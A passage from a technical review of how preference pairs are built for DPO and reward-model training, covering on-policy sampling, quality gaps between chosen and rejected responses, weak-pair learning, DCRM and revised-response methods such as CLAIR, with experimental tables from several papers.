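| None | 24.4 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 8.5 |
| Off-policy | 27.9 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 14.7 |
| On-policy | 27.3 | 15.2 | 25.1 | 15.3 |
| Half of each | 29.4 | 20.6 | 29.1 | 21.1 |

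The mixture also beat HyPO, which samples from the policy only to compute a penalty, by 20.6% to 18.1% with Tulu on UltraFeedback. Labelled samples from the policy seem to help in ways beyond keeping the policy close to the reference model.

Li and Khashabi's small overall difference is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' results, which used the same benchmark and source of prompts. Sun and colleagues' Llama 3 8B Instruct gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's. In Li and Khashabi's experiments, its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gained slightly less from its own responses than from UltraFeedback's. The experiments also used different scorers and training settings, and neither paper varied these systematically. The advantage of on-policy pairs therefore depends on more than the model, and builders should expect to run a small comparison with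 the scorer and tasks they plan to use.

### Refusals in the model's own words

A builder can sometimes get text familiar to the model and a known label without a scorer. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways Bilibili's developers made pairs to train Index-1.9B-Chat to refuse unsafe requests. In the first, the chosen response was a refusal written by a person, and the rejected response came from the SFT model. In the second, they used a system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message) to make the SFT model refuse, and its refusal became the chosen response.

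The developers chose the model's own refusals over human-written ones, which had high perplexity, meaning that the SFT model gave their wording low probability. Training towards the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, side effects that its own refusals did not have. The report gives no figures for the comparison and covers one small model, but the mechanism is plausible because DPO has much less difference in style to exploit when the model writes both responses in a pair.

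These refusals are not strictly on-policy, since the model wrote them only when the system prompt asked it to. Training on the pair still teaches the model to refuse without that prompt, in its own wording. The method works only for behaviour that instructions can reliably produce. For writing tasks, where no instruction guarantees a better story, Li and colleagues went back to sampling several responses and scoring them with a reward model.

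## How good the chosen response must be, and how much worse the rejected one

Someone building comparison data can vary the quality of the chosen response, the quality of the rejected response, and the gap between them. Any two of these determine the third, so no experiment can change just one. For example, improving the chosen response while keeping the same rejected one also widens the gap.

Partly for this reason, two papers from 2025 seem to give DPO users opposite advice. Pan and colleagues conclude that dataset builders should focus on the chosen responses, because the quality of the rejected ones has little effect. In the other paper, a model improves after training on pairs of weak responses, as long as one response in each pair is clearly weaker than the other.

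### Changing one side at a time

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The average scores were −0.9 for the best response, −3.2 for the "high" one, −4.2 for the "medium" one, −4.9 for the "low" one and −8.5 for the worst. They then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO on seven kinds of pair. The last column averages the results on GSM8K, MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following checkable instructions) and TruthfulQA.

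| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in score | AlpacaEval 2 | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

Improving the chosen response raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected response was always the worst one. Changing the rejected response, while always choosing the best one, moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

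Best-over-medium pairs have a win rate 8.4 percentage points higher than low-over-worst pairs despite a slightly smaller score gap, so the wider gap can't explain the first result. As a rough comparison, dividing the changes in win rate by the changes in score gives a gain of about 2.7 percentage points for each point of score added to the chosen side, and about 0.5 for each point taken off the rejected side. If only the gap mattered, the two gains would be equal.

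The difference is smaller on the other benchmarks, at 0.7 points for the chosen side and 0.4 for the rejected side. But it was clear again on a separate set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, where changing the chosen side moved the four-benchmark average by 2.4 points and changing the rejected side moved it by only 0.5. Poor chosen responses also did harm there, with low-over-worst pairs lowering the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

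A second experiment more closely matched the gaps between chosen and rejected scores. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the average chosen score from −5.2 to −3.0 increased the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With a gap of about 1.4, raising it from −6.6 to −3.6 increased the win rate from 21.3% to 28.4%. Pan and colleagues then kept the chosen responses and changed the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

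The authorship of the responses had a larger effect than the quality of the rejected side. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues put one of the SFT model's own responses into the pair:

| Average chosen score | No on-policy responses | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| −4.2 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

In the first row, a few on-policy responses added almost 5 points, more than the full range from varying the rejected responses. Some of that gain may come from better chosen responses, because in the described procedure the SFT model writes eight responses and the best one becomes the chosen response if it outscores the stored one. The improvement in the second row is probably overstated, because its starting score of 25.8 matches the run with low-tier chosen responses, while the average of −4.2 belongs to the medium tier, which scored 26.7.

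### Pairs in which both responses are weak

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the case for training on pairs of weak responses. They removed UltraFeedback responses from every model that users rated about the same as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or higher. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

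Geng and colleagues illustrated this effect with a toy experiment. They asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for answers with bold section headings and counted more headings as better. They then trained the model on answers with fewer headings than it usually wrote.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised, on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
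| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised training moved the model towards three headings. DPO trained it to use more and more, until nearly every word was a heading. The pairs favoured more headings without setting a limit, so a builder who wanted seven couldn't have got them this way. The same could happen with any other feature that consistently differs between the chosen and rejected responses.

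Geng and colleagues then built a full training set without a strong model or a judge. They used Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct to generate every chosen response and the 1.5B version to generate every rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised Tulu 3 8B SFT's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The released Tulu 3 model averages 63.0. It was trained on responses from much larger models, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the Tulu 3 data 4.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 for Qwen 3B's.

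The 0.4-point lead means little, because Geng and colleagues picked their best run from several learning rates, betas, dataset sizes and random seeds. Still, the weak pairs did about as well, which is impressive. They also raised OLMo 2 7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

Calling Qwen 3B "weak" needs some qualification, because in mathematics Tulu was learning from a stronger model. Qwen's average of 57.5 is close to Tulu's 57.2, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, where Tulu scored 31.2 before DPO and 42.6 after it. Pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B are better evidence that a model can surpass the one that wrote its chosen responses. They raised Tulu's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3B itself scores only 75.7.

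A model that is better overall can be worse at something important. Qwen 3B is easier to trick into unsafe answers than Qwen 1.5B, with an average resistance score of 57.6 against 71.1. After DPO on pairs of their responses, Tulu's resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tulu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the choice of Qwen models probably explains only part of the fall.

### Imitating one writer and moving away from another

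At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight. If π_c and π_r are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, the average first step therefore reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi)$$

A training step moves the policy towards the writer of the chosen response and away from the writer of the rejected one. Each paper includes an experiment that nearly isolates one of these effects.

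In the online form of DPO described earlier, the current policy writes the rejected responses. The second divergence is then zero, its minimum, so it adds nothing to the gradient and only imitation of the chosen responses remains. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' theorem that the procedure approximates supervised training when beta is small. On the Open Assistant prompts, online DPO had a win rate of 19.0%, compared with 18.7% for plain supervised training.

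Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its own responses as the chosen ones and responses from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the rejected ones. Since the larger model had nothing better than its own responses to imitate, it could improve only by moving away from the smaller model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. Moving away from a weaker model evidently can help, though the effect here was small.

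The theorem covers only rejected responses from the policy itself, so it doesn't imply that rejected responses are unimportant in general. If they come from a weaker model, the benefit of moving away from that model may outweigh the harm of imitating a mediocre chosen response, but moving away from a much better model can make the policy worse.

Geng and colleagues prove that weak pairs can help in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let *a*_c, *a*_r and *a*₀ be the cosines of these angles for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The student prefers the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's, and the useful part of its first step is proportional to

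$$(a_c-a_r)\,(1-a_0^2)$$

This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are worse than the student. The rest of the step depends on whether the teachers' errors resemble the student's, and unrelated errors rarely resemble each other in a space with many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

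The same formula suggests that weak pairs become less useful as models improve. With those two teachers, the useful part is 0.096 for a student with 80% accuracy but only 0.007 for one with 95%. The assumption that errors are unrelated may fit language models poorly, since many learn from similar text and make similar mistakes.

### How far the two findings conflict

Geng and colleagues trained the Tulu model on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The larger model always wrote the chosen response, and GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The benchmark average rose as the rating gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also helped, but further improvements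 added little once the responses came from a model about as strong as Tulu.

The plateau may explain why the rejected response mattered so little in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Their reward scores and GPT-4o's ratings are on different scales, but both can be roughly compared through the chosen response's win rate. If the reward scores behave like Bradley-Terry scores, the smallest gap among their UltraFeedback pairs, 1.3, means the chosen response would win about 79% of the time. GPT-4o preferred Qwen 3B's response to Qwen 1.5B's in 80.5% of pairs, and those pairs were already on the plateau. Pan and colleagues may therefore have varied the gap on UltraFeedback only where it no longer matters much.

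The large effect they found on the chosen side may come partly from chosen responses that were worse than the SFT model's own. UltraFeedback contains many responses from older models, and the low-tier ones may well have been worse than what Tulu would have written. Geng and colleagues also found that performance suffered when the chosen responses were below the SFT model's level. With Qwen 1.5B writing the chosen responses and Qwen 0.5B the rejected ones, the average reached only 59.3.

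The gain from better chosen responses may also level off in the results of Pan and colleagues. At a gap of about 3.5, raising the average chosen score from −5.2 to −3.0 added 8.7 points to the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Training on the best-over-low pairs, which have an average chosen score of −0.9 and a gap of 4.0, added only another 1.5 points. The two sets drew on different mixes of writers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

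The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining disagreement. Pan and colleagues base their main comparison on AlpacaEval 2, where the quality of the chosen responses had its largest effect, while the other paper averages 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. But the choice of benchmark can't explain all of the disagreement. On AlpacaEval 2 itself, Tulu had a win rate of 36.1% with Qwen's weak pairs and 32.8% with the original data, even though GPT-4o judged the original data's chosen responses to be better.

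The papers still reach different conclusions about whether it helps to improve chosen responses that are already better than the model's own. One could test this by scoring the SFT model's responses and the stored ones with the same reward model, then raising the chosen quality above the SFT model's level while holding the gap between chosen and rejected constant. Neither paper does exactly this. A builder can at least do the scoring before buying data. If the stored chosen responses score well below the model's own, replacing them is probably a better use of money than finding worse rejected ones.

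DPO can make a model worse when both responses in a pair are very good. When Qwen 72B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 32B or 14B wrote the rejected ones, DPO left Tulu below its starting average. The probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than Tulu's own. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because pairing Qwen 32B with 14B also suppresses a strong model's responses but didn't push Tulu below its starting average.

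### Using a wide gap in practice

Olmo 3's developers used a much larger gap in model size, originally pairing chosen responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. If gains level off as they did with Qwen 2.5, most of that gap is unnecessary for the average pair, but it still makes the rejected response less likely to be better than the chosen one. The developers also found that reinforcement learning improved their reasoning model more after DPO on high-contrast pairs than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

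The method doesn't transfer to every model. On Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, Curci and colleagues gained at most 1.3 points from data with one writer for the chosen responses and one for the rejected, compared with 3.2 points from a dataset with many writers.

Very small models also write badly in ways that affect length. In Geng and colleagues' data, responses averaged 777 tokens from Qwen 1.5B and 1,318 from Qwen 0.5B. They suspect that small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. DPO can then lower its loss by training the model to avoid repetition or write less, without improving the content.

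A judge can introduce the opposite bias. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 answers became about 200 characters longer. Its length-controlled win rate was lower than with the size rule, although its overall average was similar, at 62.9 against 63.4. A builder should therefore remove endless or truncated responses and compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, whether the labels come from a judge or from model size.

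### Choosing two responses from many samples

A builder who samples responses from the SFT model and scores them can directly set the quality gap between chosen and rejected. Usually, the builder pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Sampling more responses per prompt raises the highest score and lowers the lowest, which should improve both the chosen response and the gap.

Pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one doesn't keep giving better results as more responses are sampled, according to Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on such pairs, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though the training loss reached lower values with more samples.

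To find out whether the chosen or the rejected response was responsible, they picked responses that scored a set number of standard deviations from each prompt's average. The table gives win rates with 400 samples per prompt. Before training, the win rate was 23.8%.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 deviations below average | 49.1 | 50.7 |
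| 1 deviation below average | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Average | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 deviation above average | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2 deviations above average | 28.4 | |

The chosen response is the same throughout the first column. Changing the rejected one moved the win rate by as much as 20 points, compared with 2.9 for Pan and colleagues. The effect was larger because Xiao and colleagues included pairs with very narrow gaps between the two responses. When the rejected response was between the average and two standard deviations below the average, changing it had as little effect as Pan and colleagues found. Moving it close to the chosen response removed most of the benefit of training.

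The fall at the other extreme is harder to explain. Xiao and colleagues argue that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows so large that it saturates DPO's loss. But the reward model's scores only select the pair and don't appear in that loss, so a wide gap can't saturate it directly.

A more likely explanation is that the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is a different kind of text, perhaps a reply in the wrong language, a reply that repeats itself, or an answer that the reward model badly misjudged. Learning to avoid such rare failures teaches the policy little about its ordinary mistakes. A builder could check this by reading a few dozen of the lowest-scoring responses.

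Xiao and colleagues recommend using the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of only five of them as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the average, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it is on average only about 1.2 below. The gap matters little, because results barely differ in that range. With this rule, all four models they tested generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, though Llama 3 8B Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200.

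However, these gains require far more sampling. Llama's win rate rose from 45.2% to 49.1% with 400 samples, 80 times the usual five, and a rejected response two standard deviations below the average. Another group had already reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO on five samples. Most builders would probably do better to use that compute for more prompts or for fresh samples later in training.

### The gap compared with everything else that differs

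Two pairs can have the same gap in quality but differ in how much else distinguishes their responses. One reply to the late student might add an apology to the other. In a second pair, the better reply might also be longer, more formal and full of lists. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, try to measure this with the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_c-r_r)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

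Here *r*_c and *r*_r are a reward model's scores. The edit distance *e* is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and *p* is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A high DCRM means the pair has a large gap in quality relative to its other differences.

Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 500 and a log-probability difference of 60. Another has a gap of 0.03, a distance of 250 and a difference of 30. The second has a DCRM about 1.5 times as high, despite its smaller gap. (The reward model in these experiments gives scores on a narrow scale, so gaps of a few hundredths are normal.)

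Huang and Goyal trained small models on many datasets and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the resulting gain on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. The datasets with the smallest distances usually took their responses from a single source, often the model being trained, so these correlations don't show that distance itself does harm.

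Llama 3.2 1B had a length-controlled win rate of 14.2% before training and 22.8% after DPO on its own labelled samples. When it was trained instead on pairs with one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B, its win rate was 20.0% if a reward model picked the winner, but only 10.3% if Gemma's response always won. The reward model had preferred Gemma's response only about 70% of the time, so always choosing Gemma halved the average reward gap. It also meant that the label could be predicted perfectly from which model wrote the response. Always choosing the stronger model's response therefore requires a larger difference in strength than there was between these two models.

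A stronger test is to keep the same pool of responses and change only the pairing. When Huang and Goyal picked the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the largest reward gap, Llama 3.2 1B's win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8% with its own responses and from 19.4% to 21.7% with Mistral's. Llama 2 7B gained 1.9 points with Mistral's responses but close to zero with its own.

On Llama 2's own samples, leaving the reward gap out of the DCRM formula cut the win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%. Leaving out the edit distance instead raised it to 24.0%, though results on two other chat benchmarks got worse. The reward gap clearly matters more than the edit distance. The edit distance also favours short answers, because two 50-token replies can never be more than 50 edits apart. A builder who uses DCRM should check that it isn't just selecting the shortest pairs, and that the two responses in a pair aren't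 so alike that DPO lowers the probability of both.

### Whether a reward model wants the same gaps

A reward model can tolerate weak pairs better than DPO in two respects. It doesn't learn to write either response, so a weak chosen response can't harm it through imitation, and its loss stays the same if both scores rise by the same amount.

A reward model's training pairs still have to include responses as good as those the policy will write. If the pairs come only from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, they may include no two answers as good as those an 8B policy writes late in training, and the reward model would have to extrapolate. The heading experiment suggests how that could go wrong. A reward model trained on pairs that favor three headings over two could also learn that more headings are always better. The developer could at least test it on answers with 80 headings before running PPO. Geng and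 colleagues tried weak pairs only with DPO and SimPO, a related direct loss, so their success doesn't establish that such pairs would train a good reward model.

The best gap is probably narrower for a reward model as well. PPO and GRPO use it to score attempts by a single policy, and these are often close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, *n* independent labels on a pair measure the difference in score with a standard error of about

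$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,P\,(1-P)}}$$

where *P* is the chance that an annotator prefers the better response. Measuring the difference to within half a point takes about 16 labels if the responses are equally good, 52 if they are 2.4 points apart, and 600 if they are 5 points apart. When the gap is wide, nearly every annotator gives the same answer, so the labels reveal little about its exact size.

Narrow pairs are informative in this sense only if the labels reflect how close the responses are. Several human annotators will disagree about a near tie, and the reward model can learn from their disagreement that the scores are close. A single label can't convey this, and neither can labels from a fixed scorer that always prefers the higher-scoring response, because a lead of 0.1 produces the same label as a lead of 5. Collecting several labels for close pairs, or training on the scorer's estimated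 probabilities, would preserve that information.

Razin and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support for narrower gaps. Training a reward model on pairs sampled from the policy improved its accuracy on that policy's responses, and two samples from one model are usually closer in quality than responses from different models. But they varied which model wrote the responses, not the gap itself, so the improvement could equally well come from training on the policy's own text.

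Which pairs to build from the same samples therefore depends on the optimizer. From eight responses to a prompt, a builder using DPO might keep only the best and one somewhat below average. A builder training a reward model for PPO would also ask annotators to compare the best with the second best, because the reward model will have to distinguish such responses during PPO.

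## Pairs made by revising a response for the better or for the worse

Two independent responses to a prompt can differ in length, structure, tone and content at once, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. Revision gives the builder more control because an editor, who may be a person or a language model, changes only those aspects of an existing response that the builder wants training to change.

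Suppose the model drafts this reply to the professor: "I'm sorry my assignment is late. I'll send it soon." An editor could improve the draft by changing "soon" to "by Friday", or make it worse by changing "soon" to "whenever". The draft is the rejected response when paired with the "by Friday" version (a revised-better pair) and the chosen response when paired with the "whenever" version (a revised-worse pair).

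### What DPO does with each edit

The words before the edit are the same in both responses and have the same context, so their gradients cancel when DPO subtracts one log-probability from the other. The update comes only from the edited words and the words after them, whose context differs between the two responses.

Suppose the policy writes "soon" 60% of the time at this point in the sentence, "by Friday" 5% and "whenever" 0.1%. The table shows how one DPO step affects each pair, if each ending counts as a single token and the step changes the raw scores of the two endings by 1.

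| Ending | Before | After the revised-better pair | After the revised-worse pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "soon" (the model's draft) | 60% | 31% | 80% |
| "by Friday" (improved) | 5% | 19% | 2.5% |
| "whenever" (spoiled) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Anything else | 35% | 49% | 17% |

Training on the revised-better pair lowers the probability of the model's usual ending and raises the probability of one it seldom writes. "By Friday" becomes almost four times as probable, but the endings that appear in neither response together gain just as much probability. Training on the revised-worse pair makes the usual ending even more probable and lowers the probability of an ending that was already rare. It also halves the probability of "by Friday", even though nobody judged it worse than "soon".

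The effect on the model's own text is smaller across a dataset than in a single pair. If the drafts are fresh samples from the policy, the pushes on them nearly cancel across a large dataset at the start of training, as in the online form of DPO that Pan and colleagues studied. This leaves an upward push on the revisions in revised-better pairs and a downward push on the damaged text in revised-worse pairs. The downward push achieves little if the policy rarely writes such text. Lowering the raw score of "whenever" by 1 reduces its probability from 0.1% to 0.04%, while the same change would reduce a flaw that appears 20% of the time to about 8%. Under DPO, damage is therefore most useful when it reproduces mistakes the model really makes.

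This balance ends after several passes over the same stored drafts, because the drafts are no longer typical samples from the policy and the updates on them stop cancelling out. Likelihood displacement is also a risk if the model's internal representations of a draft and its revision are too similar.

### Why each revision must stay with its draft

Pan and colleagues' density-ratio formula assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent. Editing violates this assumption because the draft largely determines the revision. Suppose 50% of the model's drafts are polite, 30% are brief and 20% are curt. An editor who improves each draft by one step makes the curt ones brief and the brief ones polite, and adds a date to the polite ones.

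Polite replies now make up 30% of the chosen side and 50% of the rejected side, a ratio of 0.6. Brief replies make up 20% and 30%, a ratio of 0.67. By the formula, DPO should favour brief replies over polite ones relative to the reference model, even though the editor turned every brief reply into a polite one.

DPO trained on the actual pairs doesn't make this mistake, because its loss compares each draft with its own revision. With no contrary labels, it keeps widening the gap in favour of the polite reply, whereas IPO would stop at its fixed margin. But if the builder shuffled the revisions among different drafts for the same prompt, the formula would apply and DPO would learn the wrong ranking. So the overall frequencies of the two sides are a poor guide to the effect of training on revised pairs.

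### What a reward model learns from the same edits

A reward model fitted to the revised-better pair learns to score "by Friday" above "soon". PPO can use this immediately, since the policy already writes "by Friday" 5% of the time. A reward model fitted to the revised-worse pair learns to score "soon" above "whenever". This helps PPO little, because the policy almost never writes "whenever" and the pair doesn't directly constrain how "soon" compares with "by Friday". However, the reward-model loss doesn't pull the policy towards its existing draft, whereas DPO on a single revised-worse pair does.

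A reward model trained on either kind of pair may learn to recognise editing. Edits leave traces, such as a favourite phrase, an abrupt transition or a gap where a sentence was removed. If every pair in the dataset is revised for the better, the edited text is always preferred, so a reward model that could detect the editor's style would label every pair correctly. PPO could then raise the score by imitating that style. If every pair is revised for the worse, the edited text is always rejected. A reward model that only detected clumsy edits would still look accurate on held-out pairs from the same editor, but it would be nearly useless on the policy's own text, which nobody has edited. Malik and colleagues found that reward models detect deliberate errors more easily than natural ones, which suggests that this is a real concern.

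One remedy is to have the same editor improve some responses and worsen an equal number of others. Whether a response was edited then doesn't predict its label. The reward model might still distinguish the two kinds of editing, so a test with neutral edits is useful. The editor rewords some responses without making them better or worse, and the builder checks that their scores stay about the same. DPO can also learn from traces of editing, but it trains no separate reward model that the builder could test before the policy changes.

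### Improving the model's own drafts

Developers were revising responses before anyone tested how minimal contrasts affect training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning, while the comparisons for reinforcement learning came from a model choosing between two sampled responses. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators could edit the response they had preferred, so some prompts had three ranked responses: the edited response, the original winner and the loser. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that the edits were meant to increase the difference in quality rather than to keep the contrast small.

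Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) is designed to produce pairs with small differences. The model being trained writes a draft, and a stronger model revises it to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while keeping most of the text. The draft becomes the rejected response and the revision the chosen one.

To test the method, they built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

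- Off-policy judged pairs used UltraFeedback's existing responses and labels.
- On-policy judged pairs used two samples from Llama, with GPT-4 Turbo picking the better one.
- CLAIR pairs used a Llama draft and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it.
- "Stronger preferred" pairs used a Llama draft and an answer that GPT-4 Turbo wrote without seeing the draft.

The last dataset is the important control. Its chosen responses come from the same strong model as CLAIR's, and its rejected ones come from the same weaker model, so comparing the two datasets shows what revision contributes.

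They trained Llama on every dataset with each of five losses for 18 passes, saving a checkpoint after every pass. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, in two versions from June and August 2024. Llama started at 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August one. The table shows the best checkpoint's change in percentage points, with June first and August second.

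| Pairs | DPO | Paired KTO | Supervised, chosen only | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judged | +1.10 / +4.30 | −1.00 / +4.05 | −1.95 / +2.85 | +0.80 / +4.65 | +2.70 / +4.80 |
| On-policy judged | +4.00 / +5.20 | +2.45 / +5.05 | +0.65 / +4.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 | +3.65 / +4.25 |
| CLAIR | +0.55 / +5.05 | +2.15 / +4.65 | +0.65 / +2.70 | +7.65 / +5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.20 / +2.25 | +2.45 / +5.05 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / +1.65 |

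Some of the supervised figures look wrong. For off-policy pairs in June, the paper's average over the 18 checkpoints is higher than the best checkpoint's score. The June results for on-policy and CLAIR pairs are identical, including the standard deviation. The DPO results don't have these problems, and neither does the best result, CLAIR with APO-zero.

That best result, a gain of 7.65 points on the June questions, closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. Training on the same CLAIR pairs with DPO gained only 0.55 points. Training with DPO on GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers lowered the score by 5.0 points in June and 3.1 in August.

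Supervised training on those independent answers gained 5.05 points on the August questions, almost twice as much as supervised training on CLAIR's revisions. The answers were apparently good to imitate, but contrasting them with Llama's drafts did harm, most likely because DPO exaggerated differences between the two authors that had nothing to do with quality. A revision keeps much of the draft's content and structure, so the pair has fewer such differences. In the weak-over-weaker experiments, a fixed pair of authors did help DPO, but neither author was the model being trained.

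D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked probabilities on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. The policy gave high probability to both responses in the on-policy judged pairs and low probability to both in the off-policy ones. In the CLAIR and stronger-preferred pairs, it gave high probability to the rejected response and low probability to the chosen one. Training on CLAIR pairs narrowed that gap, but the model still gave its own draft a higher probability than the revision. The probability curves for CLAIR and stronger-preferred pairs looked alike, so a builder could not have used them alone to tell the useful dataset from the harmful one.

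### How much of the gain to believe

The 7.65-point gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, measured on the same questions used to select it. Across all 18, CLAIR with APO-zero gained an average of 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August. These averages are a better guide to what a builder might get. They are also the highest in the experiment, so the result isn't just due to one lucky checkpoint.

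The evidence for a difference between the losses is weaker. For the same training runs on CLAIR pairs, APO-zero leads DPO by 7.1 points on the June questions but by 0.9 on the August ones, so the claim that revised pairs need an anchored loss rests mostly on the June questions. The number of training passes may also have put DPO at a disadvantage, because the labels are fixed by construction and DPO never stops widening the gap. A developer who makes one or two passes might see a smaller difference.

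For builders who plan to use ordinary DPO, on-policy judged pairs were the safer choice. They beat CLAIR pairs 4.00 to 0.55 on the June questions and were about level on the August ones. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose by 4.98 points with on-policy judged pairs and 2.65 with CLAIR pairs. The largest gain from any combination on that benchmark was 7.63 points, from on-policy judged pairs with APO-down, while CLAIR pairs with APO-zero gained 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the AlpacaEval 2 results less weight because its judge has no reference answers and because they could afford to test only two checkpoints per run.

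The revisions were also fairly large, leaving CLAIR pairs only slightly more alike than two independent samples from Llama. CLAIR pairs shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for the independent samples, and their average edit distance was 1,108 characters, compared with 1,258. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say CLAIR has the best contrasts by a wide margin, but the margin is wide only against pairs from different models.

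In their own example, Llama's draft said that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, when three were. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number, but it also removed a closing question and added a remark about the city's culinary reputation. The instruction to make responses more engaging encourages such additions. With DPO, training on these pairs lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters, compared with 341 for on-policy judged pairs. A builder who wants the model to learn only the correction should ask the editor to change nothing else.

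### When the revision is no better than the draft

Making a pair by revising a response for the better requires an editor that can find something to improve. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the same model as writer and editor. Yi-34B-Chat answered each prompt and was then told to improve its answer. GPT-4 preferred the revision only 55.5% of the time, and a smaller preference model preferred it 50.5% of the time. With about 200 pairs, neither figure is clearly different from 50%. When the revision lost, it was often because the first answer was already good enough and the revision only added detail.

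The builder had still labelled every revision as chosen, so there were no conflicting labels to limit how far DPO could favour the extra detail. An easy safeguard is to have a judge compare each revision with its draft and discard the revisions that are not better, though a judge biased towards long answers will keep the wrong ones. Two other ways of creating pairs were more reliable in the same experiment. GPT-4 preferred the intended winner 88% of the time when a 34-billion-parameter model wrote it and a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the loser, and 91.5% of the time when Yi-34B described what would make a good or a bad answer before writing it.

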